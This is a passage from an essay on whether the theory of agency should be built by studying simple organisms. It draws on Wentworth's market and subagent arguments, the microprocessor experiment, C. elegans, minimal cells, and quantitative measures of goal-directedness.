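Okasha's worry applies to this modest version. He told Quanta that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, which is what biologists call an organism's ability to respond differently to different conditions. A plant that grows taller in the shade is plastic, and so is *E. coli* when it switches sugars. Even the most gene-centred biologists have always accepted this. To say something new, defenders of agency would have to count only some kinds of plasticity as agency. James's frog example suggests one way to do it, which is to measure how many different routes an organism can find to the same end when somebody blocks the usual one. Potter's measures might provide others. If such a measure could rank *E. coli*, *Amoeba proteus* and *Stentor*, and the ranking predicted something biologists didn't already know, "agency" would be more than a synonym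 for plasticity.

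## The case for starting with simple organisms

Shmi's argument for amoebas relied on the continuity claim, which is shaky. Four other arguments for starting with simple creatures don't need that claim, though most of them favour something other than an amoeba.

### Distrust of introspection

Shmi thought that introspection misleads people about agency, since evolution never selected it for accuracy. Introspection includes a feeling of free will and experiences such as the redness of red, which may have nothing to do with how agents work. Nobody can introspect on an amoeba, so anyone who studies one has to go by what it does and what it is made of.

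The premises are plausible. Introspection can also miss things that are there. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) points out that fluent translators don't notice themselves matching words between languages, yet no reasonable account of what they do could leave out their concepts and beliefs. A participant in the 2022 exchange similarly complained that nobody knows how a hunter manages to shoot pheasants, so people make up stories based on how it feels. The participant suggested looking instead at an automatic anti-aircraft gun, because an engineer can open it and check whether it contains a model of the plane.

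The example of an anti-aircraft gun doesn't support starting with amoebas in particular. Distrust of introspection is a reason to study agents from the outside, and researchers can do that with machines, squirrels or people. Psychologists watched what people chose, without asking how it felt, and found that a third option changes their preferences. Utility theory is also about choices. People even have an advantage as subjects that doesn't depend on introspection because, as one of Shmi's critics noted, they sometimes write down the logic they are following, and others can then check it.

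Studying cells doesn't remove the inside view either. Biologists who say that a slime mould "remembers" a meal took the word from their own experience of remembering. Wentworth relies on such intuitions when he expects biologists' talk of *E. coli*'s goals to have a mathematical counterpart. He and Shmi could both be right, because a biologist can check a hunch about a bacterium against what it does next. But they can't both cite the unreliability of intuition as a reason to study cells.

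Some biologists make the same case without mentioning introspection. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) want the study of cognition to work upwards from early in evolutionary history instead of starting with armchair theorizing. They also think cognition might begin below the cell, in networks of molecules, so even on their view the cell may not be the place to start.

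### Testing theory on real systems

In his 2019 proposal, Wentworth worries that people who work only on mathematical theory can manipulate symbols without knowing which direction would be progress. He proposes taking the best existing theory of agents, picking a real system that it ought to cover, and trying to work out that system's world model and utility function. The researcher learns something about the system if this succeeds, and otherwise finds a gap in the theory and an example to guide the repair.

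The repaired theory still has to be about effective pursuit of goals in general. So Wentworth wouldn't accept prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, as a repair. It predicts human choices well, but there is no reason to expect other effective agents to choose the same way.

Wentworth tried the method on financial markets. The theory he tested rests on coherence theorems, according to which, roughly, a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with. Markets are very hard to exploit like this, because traders quickly take any sure profit. By this theory, then, a market should have a utility function, but Wentworth looked for one and concluded that in general it doesn't exist.

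A market with two traders shows where the difficulty comes from. Alice always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and a quarter in Google shares, and Bob does the opposite. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, Apple makes up 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2 of their combined wealth, so one Apple share trades for one Google share. If Alice has five-sixths of the wealth, Apple makes up 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3, so one Apple share trades for two Google shares. An outsider offers three Google shares for two Apple shares. The market accepts if the traders are equally rich but refuses if Alice has five-sixths of the wealth, although it holds the same shares in both cases.

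The trades the market will accept therefore depend on how wealth is distributed inside it, which outsiders can't see. Wentworth told AXRP that this distribution depends on the market's history. A market that goes from 100 shares of each company to 150 might end up willing to trade one company's shares for the other's at one for one or two for one, depending on the route it took.

The example of Alice and Bob doesn't quite establish this, because the two markets have to start with different distributions of wealth. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI says that there are supposed to be cases where only the route differs and not the starting point, but that he hasn't constructed one. Two other researchers searched the economics literature and found no theorem general enough to show that markets lack a utility function.

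In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth repaired the theory by replacing the single agent with a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member ends up worse off. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any set of preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences don't run in a circle. A committee with one member is an ordinary utility maximiser, so the old theory is a special case. He also guessed that people are more like committees than single maximisers.

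Soares later persuaded him that the lesson was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, explains why with the example of a shared pizza. John gives pepperoni a utility of 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. They swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one, so John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No single utility function fits the pair. If a function gave equal utility to toppings that they never swap in either direction, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then have to equal pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

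But the vetoes can leave both John and David worse off on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they will have a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy, or an anchovy pizza and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they keep whichever pizza they have, which is worth 1.5 to John on average and 2 to David. If both agree before the toss to give up these vetoes, they get anchovy or pepperoni, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. Once they have agreed, they jointly rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and a utility function can represent that ranking. When one offer is more likely than the other, they can make a similar deal by giving up their vetoes with suitably chosen probabilities. Traders who can sign contracts have the same incentive, so a market of such traders should tend to become a single utility maximiser.

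A critic replied that the vetoes leave John and David worse off only because they don't look ahead. If they knew both swaps were coming, they could accept the anchovy and then swap it for the pepperoni, without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two.

How Soares argued matters more for the study of organisms than whether he or Wentworth was right about markets. Wentworth took the mismatch between the theory and real markets as evidence against the theory. Soares took it as evidence that real markets fall short, since clever enough participants would find a way to collect the available gain. The same choice arises whenever a real system doesn't match a theory, and it will often be hard to make when the system is an amoeba. Evolution can preserve traits that work without being optimal, so a cell that departs from the theory may just be doing badly.

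Wentworth answered that a pancreas and a brain region won't make side trades in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, whatever arguments of this kind conclude. He still expected to learn something about intelligence from how they share ATP and from the energy "market" inside a bacterium. Soares accepted that many real systems pass up certain gains but didn't see why this mattered much for AI safety. The two wanted different theories. A bacterium is good evidence about how real goal-seeking systems behave, but much poorer evidence about how a system that wasted nothing would behave.

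The market example was useful even though Wentworth withdrew it. Soares conceded that he had sometimes blurred the condition that outsiders can't drain a system's resources with the condition that the system never passes up a guaranteed gain, and separating the two makes the theory clearer. But a market is made of people, and it is hard to find an example of an organism that has been as useful to the theory.

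Nakamura and Kobayashi's work on *E. coli* is probably the closest anyone has come to applying Wentworth's method to a cell. But when one of their fitted numbers came out far too low, they looked for the reason in the cell and the measurements, and didn't revise the theory of ideal agents. Biologists borrowed integral control from engineering, rather than the reverse. *Physarum* does break the rule that a third option shouldn't change the ranking of the first two, but psychologists already knew that people break it too. Wentworth's strategy may yet lead to a correction to the theory based on a cell, but so far its record supports studying real systems without giving much reason to prefer the simplest ones.

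### Newton before Einstein

Wentworth anticipated the objection that organisms lack the features that matter most for advanced AI. A bacterium can't reflect on its own reasoning, or plan changes to itself and carry them out. He agreed that a theory based only on existing agents would probably be incomplete, but replied that nobody works out general relativity before Newtonian gravity. Einstein's theory gives almost the same answers as Newton's where speeds are low and gravity is weak. A final theory of agents would likewise have to reproduce the simpler theory wherever that theory holds.

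The comparison assumes that reducing some quantity would take us from a planner that redesigns itself to a bacterium, as reducing a known quantity takes physicists from Einstein's theory to Newton's. Nobody knows what that quantity is for agents. One candidate is the amount of information an agent receives, and Nakamura and Kobayashi derived something like the cell's chemistry by giving an ideal agent very noisy readings. Reflection is harder to treat this way, because a bacterium seems to have none.

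The requirement that the theories agree also doesn't determine which to find first. A researcher could find the general theory and then check it against cells. A final theory must give the right answers about people too, so the requirement is no more a reason to start with amoebas than with people.

In his interview with AXRP, Wentworth also said that Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and could tell he had the right concepts because a simple law connected them. Wentworth expects the same to be true of agency, optimisation, intelligence and world models. If he is right, a good starting system would need to have all of them, but people disagree about whether anything in a cell counts as a world model.

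Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a more direct objection with him. People are trying to build AI systems that are good at being agents, and those systems may also try to improve themselves. The powerful AI that safety researchers worry about may therefore resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles *E. coli*, so studying the ideal would make sense.

Wentworth agreed that the ideal matters, as the limit that real agents approach. He expects a human to be closer to it than a bacterium is, and both to be much closer than a rock. But researchers start with an intuition about how something works and develop the mathematics from there, rather than searching through all possible theorems. Wentworth thinks that intuitions about ideal agents have to come from looking at real ones. If real agents don't fit the mathematics of the ideal, that is a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong.

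History supports Wentworth's account of where the ideas come from. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a form of expected utility in 1738 to explain why sensible people wouldn't pay much to play a certain gambling game. But the hint is weaker than Wentworth made it sound, because his example was the market and Bernoulli was thinking about gamblers. By Wentworth's own ordering, people are closer to the ideal than bacteria are, so they should reveal more about it unless they are too complicated to study. His reply answers someone who wants to study only ideal agents, but not someone who wants to study people.

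### What took evolution longest

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers should begin with sensing and movement because these took evolution much longer to develop than language and reasoning. *Intelligence without representation* (1991) dates the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish and insects to around 500 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form arrived 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks inferred that sensing and moving well are the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can do both. He built robots that wandered, avoided obstacles and followed corridors much as insects do, and planned to add more complex skills on top of these.

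Kirsh summarises the challenge as the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. In his sense, having a concept means being able to recognise that several things share a property and to consider whether something else might have it too. He thought Brooks had shown something important about tasks in which the surroundings contain enough information to guide each step. For example, someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can try a piece and see whether it fits. They don't need to plan ahead, because one correct placement never prevents another.

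Preparing tea for guests requires more than simple control. The host has to work out how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups, and stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the sitting room. Simple control can handle the pouring. Kirsh listed other activities that require more than the senses supply at the moment, such as predicting what somebody else will do, taking precautions or following advice. He didn't think that success with insect behaviour proved that the same approach would lead to these.

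Kirsh also had an answer to the argument from time. A species passes on its gains very slowly through its genes, while people with language can pass on what they learn within a lifetime. He suggested that this might explain why the higher skills appeared so quickly. If he is right, those skills arrived late and suddenly because people had a faster way of accumulating skills, and the timing is only weak evidence of how hard the skills are.

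Even setting language aside, the time an ability took to evolve is a doubtful measure of its difficulty. On Brooks's dates, about three billion years separate the first cells from the first fish, which makes the single-celled stage look like the hardest. But nobody can say how much of that time went into sensing and moving, and how much into other changes, such as more complex cells or multicellular bodies. An ability can also appear late because earlier creatures had little use for it.

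Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning (the study of how systems learn by trial and error from rewards), holds a view close to Brooks's. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview on his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel wanted to know what makes humans special, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton was more interested in what humans share with other animals. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is only a thin layer on top.

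Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture. A person living in the Arctic can't work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely. The method has many steps, and people learn it by copying their elders, who learned it the same way. Sutton agreed with this account but still called such learning a small addition to trial and error.

Even if Sutton is right, squirrels are very different from amoebas. He values squirrels' ability to try things, see what follows and change what they do. Researchers still disagree about whether any single cell learns even a simple association. Sutton's argument supports starting with animals that are simple compared with people, and most of these have brains.

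### Building and understanding

Engineers built today's most capable AI by training large neural networks to predict human text and then training them further on tasks such as solving mathematical problems, rather than by working up from robot insects or artificial squirrels. By the time Patel interviewed Sutton, models of this kind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world from experience.

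Sutton has not changed his mind since. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes language models as a good and a bad example of his "bitter lesson", the principle that methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The models used enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on a finite supply of human writing. He also objects that their internal settings stay fixed while people use them, so they don't keep learning as animals do.

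Whether or not that prediction comes true, engineers have built systems that reason well without first reproducing a simple animal. Brooks's argument is therefore wrong as a claim about the order in which people must build things. But engineers may have been able to skip the long early stages only because evolution had already gone through them. The networks learned from text written by people, who had the benefit of all that evolution. In Patel's interview, Sutton describes language models as mimicking beings that have a model of the world.

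The success of these networks has much less bearing on how to *understand* intelligence. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Similarly, engineers choose how to train a network but don't design the resulting mechanism, and they can't see how it works just by looking at the network's numbers. Wentworth's puzzle about *E. coli* is similar, because researchers can simulate the cell's chemistry and still not know what, if anything, the cell is trying to do.

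According to Kirsh, Brooks also held that researchers would never correctly understand the small part of behaviour that involves reasoning unless they first understood the rest. Refuting this claim would take more than building a better network. A good explanation of how such a network reasons would refute it, if researchers found that explanation without relying on studies of insects.

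## Why a simple organism may not be a simple agent

The case for starting with simple organisms assumes that they are easier to understand than people. A bacterium is simpler as a mechanism, since it has far fewer parts than a person. But understanding a system as an agent means identifying its goals, its beliefs and how it chooses, and having fewer parts doesn't necessarily make these easier to identify.

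A chess program may have many thousands of lines of code, but anyone who knows the rules can tell within a few moves that it is playing to win. Two short equations capture much of the logic by which *E. coli* steers, yet people still disagree about whether it is pursuing sugar, survival or nothing. A researcher who studies bacteria instead of people may therefore get a simpler mechanism but find it harder to identify the goal.

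### The reply to Shmi, step by step

The commenter who compared Shmi's title to Mesopotamian clay tokens was making this point. Their argument was roughly as follows:

1. Amoebas have fewer parts than people, so they are easier to study.
2. People want to understand agency largely because of abilities that amoebas almost entirely lack.
3. Whatever amoebas do share with people is mixed up with a lot of irrelevant machinery.
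4. A developed form of something can show its essentials more clearly than an early form does.
5. So researchers can study agency in people, or in the abstract, without studying amoebas first.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which the example of clay tokens is meant to support. Mesopotamian accountants used a differently shaped token for each kind of good, such as a jar of oil or a measure of grain. Someone learning addition from these tokens would also have to learn a good deal about oil and grain, while a child counting on her fingers would learn addition much faster.

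Shmi answered that the comparison works only because we already understand addition. If we didn't, and had only a mysterious board with blinking lights, it might make sense to go back to the tokens. Shmi suggested going back to basics with agency too, since nobody understands it. The commenter agreed that the tokens would be worth a look, but thought it would be a mistake not to think abstractly as well, because people can invent addition just by trying to count things. This seems right about addition, but whether it also applies to agency depends on whether people have anything as reliable as counting to start from. Utility theory is the best candidate, and people did develop it without studying cells.

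Another participant defended Shmi with the example of a lift. They argued that nobody who fully understands a lift could still find ropes and pulleys mysterious, and that pulleys were a step towards inventing lifts. The first point defends Shmi's title in its literal sense. "You can't understand human agency without understanding amoeba agency" means that anyone who understands human agency also understands amoeba agency. But that could be true even if they studied humans first and came to understand amoebas as a result, so it doesn't show which to study first.

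It also holds only if the simple thing and the complicated thing work on the same principle. The commenter had left open whether amoebas and humans do. Some lifts use a hydraulic piston, and someone who had studied only those might know nothing about pulleys.

The participant who brought up lifts also pointed out that nobody can study the essence of cognition directly, only particular systems that have many other features too. Comparing many different examples could help to separate what is essential to cognition from those other features. That is a good reason to include amoebas, but an equally good reason to include people and machines.

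### Adding 5 and 3

The commenter had a second comparison, which is more precise. A plainly written program for addition is easier to understand than a readout from the registers of a highly optimised one, even if the plain program is too slow for anyone to use. (Registers are the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on.)

Suppose an observer can read two registers of an unfamiliar processor and sees these pairs, one after another:

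(5, 3), (6, 2), (4, 4), (0, 8), (8, 0)

At first the processor seems to move one unit at a time from right to left. If that pattern continued, the next pair would be (7, 1), but it is (4, 4). The left register then empties into the right one, and afterwards everything moves back.

The short rule behind this adds the two numbers in binary, column by column, without carrying, so that two 1s make 0. It puts the result in the left register and the carries in the right register, with each carry moved one column to the left. It repeats these steps until there are no carries.

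| Step | Left register | Right register |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0101 (5) | 0011 (3) |
| 1 | 0110 (6) | 0010 (2) |
| 2 | 0100 (4) | 0100 (4) |
| 3 | 0000 (0) | 1000 (8) |
| 4 | 1000 (8) | 0000 (0) |

This rule performs addition because the sum without carries, plus the carries, always equals the original total. The two registers therefore add up to 8 at every step, and once no carries remain, the left register holds the whole total.

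An observer could notice from the readout alone that every pair adds up to 8, but probably only someone who already knew about addition would think to check. More readouts might not help much. The processor takes one step to add 5 and 2, ending at (7, 0), but four steps to add 7 and 1, even though adding 1 is about the easiest kind of addition.

The plain program would repeatedly subtract one from the right register and add one to the left until the right register reached zero. Its readout would be (5, 3), (6, 2), (7, 1), (8, 0), which is easy to follow. But it would need about a billion steps to add two numbers of around a billion, while the method with carries needs about thirty at most. Natural selection also tends to favour whatever is fast and uses few resources, whether or not anyone can understand it, so we might expect the inside of a cell to look more like the confusing readout than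 the plain one.

This comparison is a little unfair to biologists, who can also remove a part of the cell, or add more of it, and see what changes. In *E. coli*, they have found something like the processor's rule in the equations for kinase activity and methylation. Wentworth's puzzle is that nobody has a one-line argument from the cell's equations to a goal, as there is from the processor's rule to addition.

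### Neuroscience on a microchip

Researchers can test whether the usual methods of biology reveal how a system works only if they already know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied the simulated chip as if it were an animal's brain.

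The researchers first analyzed the chip's wiring with a method for finding types of cell in brain tissue. It sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. They then removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games. A transistor in this last group is part of something like an adder, which one game needed while starting up and another didn't, but a neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might conclude that the part was for Donkey Kong.

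Other methods also gave results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched on much more often after the screen showed a pixel of a particular brightness, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip rose and fell in rhythms resembling brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between areas correctly identified some connections but missed others. A search for the main patterns in all the transistors' activity found the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

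Any student of computer engineering can learn how this chip works, and Jonas and Kording had a perfect record of its activity, so neither complexity nor lack of data explains the failure. They warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, because the two differ in many ways. They also suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

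Simple organisms are easier to study because their behaviours are easier to separate. Biologists can set up an experiment in which *E. coli* does little except respond to one attractant. By changing the amounts of particular proteins and measuring how the kinase responded, they worked out how the cell steers, using much the same methods that did so badly on the chip. But a theory of agency also has to explain how a system chooses between several things it could do, and an experiment that isolates one behaviour leaves this out.

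### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, less than a tenth of the number of transistors in the chip, and biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986. We still don't know how the worm decides what to do, so having few parts is not enough to make an animal's decisions understandable.

In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) say that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, its neural activity and its behaviour "remains unresolved". The map they used includes 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 electrical connections, but it doesn't show whether a chemical synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Biologists still lack the recordings that would settle this, so they commonly assume that 26 of the neurons inhibit others and the rest excite them.

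Sar and colleagues simulated the network, stimulated one neuron at a time and grouped together the neurons that responded alike. The circuits for crawling forwards and backwards fell largely into separate groups, while the circuits for sensing chemicals and touch were spread over several. This held when they predicted which synapses inhibit from gene activity instead of relying on the usual assumption. Their work suggests that some behaviours have their own circuits, while others depend on activity across much of the network. However, researchers don't agree on whether groups of closely connected neurons each do a particular job, and recordings from freely moving worms show that activity reorganises when the worm switches from roaming to staying put, even though the wiring stays the same.

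*Connectomes*, a 2026 review of wiring maps in neuroscience, says that such a map is necessary but not sufficient for simulating a brain. The signs and strengths of the connections have to come from other data, and the simulation shows the brain in only one of its possible states. Plenty of other data on the worm exist. *CeDNe*, which presents software for modelling the worm's nervous system, lists maps of gene activity, chemical signalling and neural activity, but says that researchers have lacked a framework for combining them on a large scale.

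Biologists understand least about how the worm makes decisions, which is what matters most for agency. According to *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), experimenters have partly worked out how sensory neurons respond to stimuli and how motor neurons coordinate the muscles, but they know relatively little about how the neurons in between jointly make decisions. Biologists know more about how the worm steers towards salt. It compares the concentration from one swing of its head to the next, and they can trace the signal from the neurons that detect salt to those that bend the neck. But the bacterium *E. coli* also navigates by comparing concentrations over time.

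### A whole cell in a computer

Researchers have got further with single cells. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of the complete life cycle of a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A, from copying its DNA to dividing in two. Biologists had cut its genome to fewer than 500 genes, close to the minimum it needs to grow and reproduce. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that one 105-minute cycle took six days to compute, and that the simulated cycles came within two minutes of the real length on average. The simulation doesn't follow individual atoms, but it includes chance, so every simulated cell is different and the researchers can predict how much cells vary as well as what they do on average.

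Researchers' account of this cell's mechanism is about as complete as any they have for a living thing. But it is of little use for studying agency, because the cell does so little. It can't swim or steer, and it has nowhere it needs to go because it lives in a rich nutrient broth. To get a cell simple enough to simulate, biologists had to use one that is much less like an agent than *E. coli*.

Biologists can also simulate a cell without knowing what all its parts are for. The simulation has to account for every gene, but in an earlier count by JCVI, the institute that made the cell, 92 of its 493 genes had no known function. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, studied a closely related strain with even fewer genes. About 15% of them still have no known function, although the cell needs nearly all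 of them to grow properly. Mushegian and colleagues predicted functions for about a quarter of the uncharacterized proteins. Several are related to parts of bacterial immune systems, which is surprising in a cell that biologists designed for the laboratory.

Even in *E. coli*, one of the most closely studied organisms, 738 genes (15.5% of the total) have no known function. Vaccaro, Mengoni and Fagorzi (2026), in *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, think that a substantial share of such genes in microbes are for dealing with other organisms. Biologists would then have missed what these genes do because they usually grow bacteria alone. There is some evidence for this, since biologists found many of the systems that bacteria use against viruses among genes of unknown function, and these genes are inactive in ordinary laboratory conditions. If Vaccaro and colleagues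 are right, a bacterium in a dish seems simpler than it is, partly because it faces few demands there. Anyone who listed its goals by watching it in the dish would probably miss some.

### One behaviour, many goals

A longer list of behaviours would still not settle what the cell's goals are. Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a goal is "heavily underdetermined" by actual behaviour, which means the same behaviour fits many goals.

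The processor that added 5 and 3 can show how this happens. Suppose it only receives pairs such as 5 and 2, which never have a 1 in the same binary column. Addition then involves no carrying, so it gives the same answer as a different operation, which puts a 1 in every column where either number has one. Both give 7 for 5 and 2. As long as the processor gets only such pairs, nobody can tell from its answers which operation it performs. The pair 5 and 3 would distinguish the two operations, because addition gives 8 and the other gives 7.

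Okasha discusses a similar case in nature, from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought this benefits them by keeping their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. In a lake, the plankton would move in much the same way whether they were seeking a certain level of light or a safe depth. An experimenter can use artificial lights to separate the two goals and find that the plankton follow the light. Experiments can therefore reduce underdetermination, but they can only decide between goals that somebody has thought of and found a way to separate.

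In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne quote Okasha's point and give the example that organisms reliably tend towards death, which shows that even the most dependable outcome need not be a goal. They also ask whether a stem cell's goal is to turn into a specialised cell and, if it dies without doing so, whether dying was its goal all along. If the only evidence for a goal is what the cell ended up doing, the goal can't explain why the cell did it.

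We also can't identify an organism's goals by asking what would be good for it. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. The mating shortens a male's life but increases the number of offspring he leaves. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that, except in animals that can represent their own goals, talk of goals makes sense only if it refers to what natural selection favoured in the past.

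That rules out death as the goal of *E. coli*, but it leaves several other possible goals. Swimming up a gradient leads to food, which leads to growth and then offspring, and selection favoured all of these together. Okasha points out that choosing one effect in such a chain as *the* effect that matters is partly conventional.

Okasha suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal, instead of relying on behaviour. The system would compare this state with how things are and act to remove any difference. The representation needn't be conscious, and Okasha isn't sure that every apparently goal-directed process in biology has one.

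By this test, it is easier to find the goal in a thermostat than in *E. coli*. The thermostat's dial is set to 20 degrees and that is the temperature it brings about, whereas the bacterium's feedback loop restores only the resting activity of an enzyme. Perhaps the goal is easier to find in the thermostat because somebody designed it with a goal in mind and gave it a dial.

Examining how an organism produces its behavior can also show that an apparent goal or plan isn't there. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the route before they set off. Okasha describes experiments which revealed that they don't plan the route, but choose their direction at each moment using a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view.

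### Does *E. coli* have any one set of wants?

When Wentworth proposed studying real-world agents in 2019, a commenter questioned whether *E. coli* has any wants to discover. Perhaps people ascribe wants to it because doing so is a convenient way to think about something complicated. There might then be several good ways to ascribe them, each with advantages and disadvantages, and none clearly best.

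Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, develops a similar view using the slime mould *Physarum*. A control theorist describes the mould as a network of feedback loops, a developmental biologist as a system with goals at several levels, and a computer scientist as an optimisation algorithm. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent. Hallgren regards these as different ways of compressing the same behaviour, each useful for different predictions, and says none is simply wrong.

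Some descriptions of *Physarum* do badly when tested, though. The cognitive scientist in Hallgren's account predicts that it will only react to present conditions, but in Saigusa and Nakagaki's experiment it slowed down when a spell of cold air was due. In Hallgren's equation for the control theorist, each stretch of tube moves towards a preferred density of material, and differences between neighbouring stretches even out. That would leave some material in every tube, so the equation can't explain how the slime mould abandons all but the shortest route, which Nakagaki's flow model does explain. There may be more than one good description of *Physarum*, but an observer can't choose just any description.

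Wentworth replied to the commenter that some levels of description are natural, no matter who is looking. His example was fluid flow. Physicists describe a river with the Navier–Stokes equations, which track only averages, such as the density and momentum in each small region, rather than every molecule.

The commenter accepted that good descriptions exist but thought there were too many of them. For example, descriptions of a person alone and of the person together with their phone might both predict surprisingly well. The commenter thought it would be simple but wrong to choose whichever description predicted best.

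Wentworth answered that prediction isn't the only test. The averages in the Navier–Stokes equations are special because they are enough to predict one another, a property he calls closure. Given the density and momentum in one region and its neighbours, along with general properties of the fluid, a physicist can work out what they will be a moment later. If she also wanted to predict how lopsided the spread of molecular speeds was in each region, she would need further statistics, and others to predict those. If she ignored the density in a few regions, her predictions would soon go wrong everywhere else. Wentworth expects that a level of description that includes wants has something like closure for human beings, and that it has few close rivals.

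The fluid is a good example of a natural level, but in a bacterium, a description with closure may not involve wants. Someone who knows the kinase activity and methylation of *E. coli*, and how the concentration around it is changing, can use the two equations to predict its kinase activity and methylation a moment later. The description of the cell as a feedback controller therefore has closure, at least roughly, without including any wants. So Wentworth could be right that natural levels exist, and the commenter could still be right that *E. coli* has no one set of wants. People may be different. No description of a person's neurons that is short enough to use comes close to closure, but what she wants and believes today is a fairly good guide to what she will want and believe tomorrow.

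### Measuring how agent-like a system is

Dennett counted something as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behavior. Some AI researchers have tried to quantify this.

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare two ways of describing a system. An observer can treat it as a device, with a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, with a goal, and predict what it will do by calculating how best to achieve that goal. The observer gives shorter descriptions a higher starting probability, then watches the system and uses Bayes's rule to update the probability that it is an agent. The researchers tried this method on the movements of an object in a small grid.

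Whether a system is more likely to be an agent or a device can depend on how many kinds of setting it meets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it takes 30 bits to state the system's goal and 10 bits to state a rule for its behavior in one kind of setting, and that each additional bit halves a description's starting probability. Suppose also that both descriptions predict the behavior equally well. If the system meets only one kind of setting, the device description is 20 bits shorter, so the odds are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, that the system is a device. If it meets five kinds and needs a different rule for each, the rules take 50 bits while the goal still takes 30, so the odds are about a million to one that it is an agent.

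A cell that does one task in a narrow range of settings never gets past the beginning of this example. One rule covers everything an observer sees it do, so there is nothing for a goal to summarise. This is the most exact form of the trade-off between the two kinds of simplicity. A simpler mechanism has a shorter description as a device, which is harder for a description in terms of goals to improve on.

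Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They compare a model in which the system pursues some goal, though perhaps imperfectly, with the assumption that it chooses at random. If the system has *n* options and the best such model gives probability *p* to the one it takes, the score for that choice is

log₂ *p* − log₂ (1/*n*)

and the observer averages this over the situations that the system might face. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and always goes to it. The model gives its choice a probability of 1, and there are two options, so the score is 1 bit. A mouse that wandered at random would score 0.

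We can make a rough estimate for *E. coli*. In the shallow gradients that Mattingly and colleagues studied, it climbed at about 4% of its swimming speed. A cell confined to a line would do this if it spent 52% of its time heading up and 48% heading down. Treating each second as a fresh choice between the two, the average score is

0.52 × log₂ (0.52/0.5) + 0.48 × log₂ (0.48/0.5) ≈ 0.001 bits

or about a thousandth of the mouse's. Scores for successive choices add up, so the cell would take about a quarter of an hour to show as much goal-directedness as the mouse does in one turn. A thermostat that always switches the heating on when the room is too cold, and off when it isn't, scores as well as the mouse.

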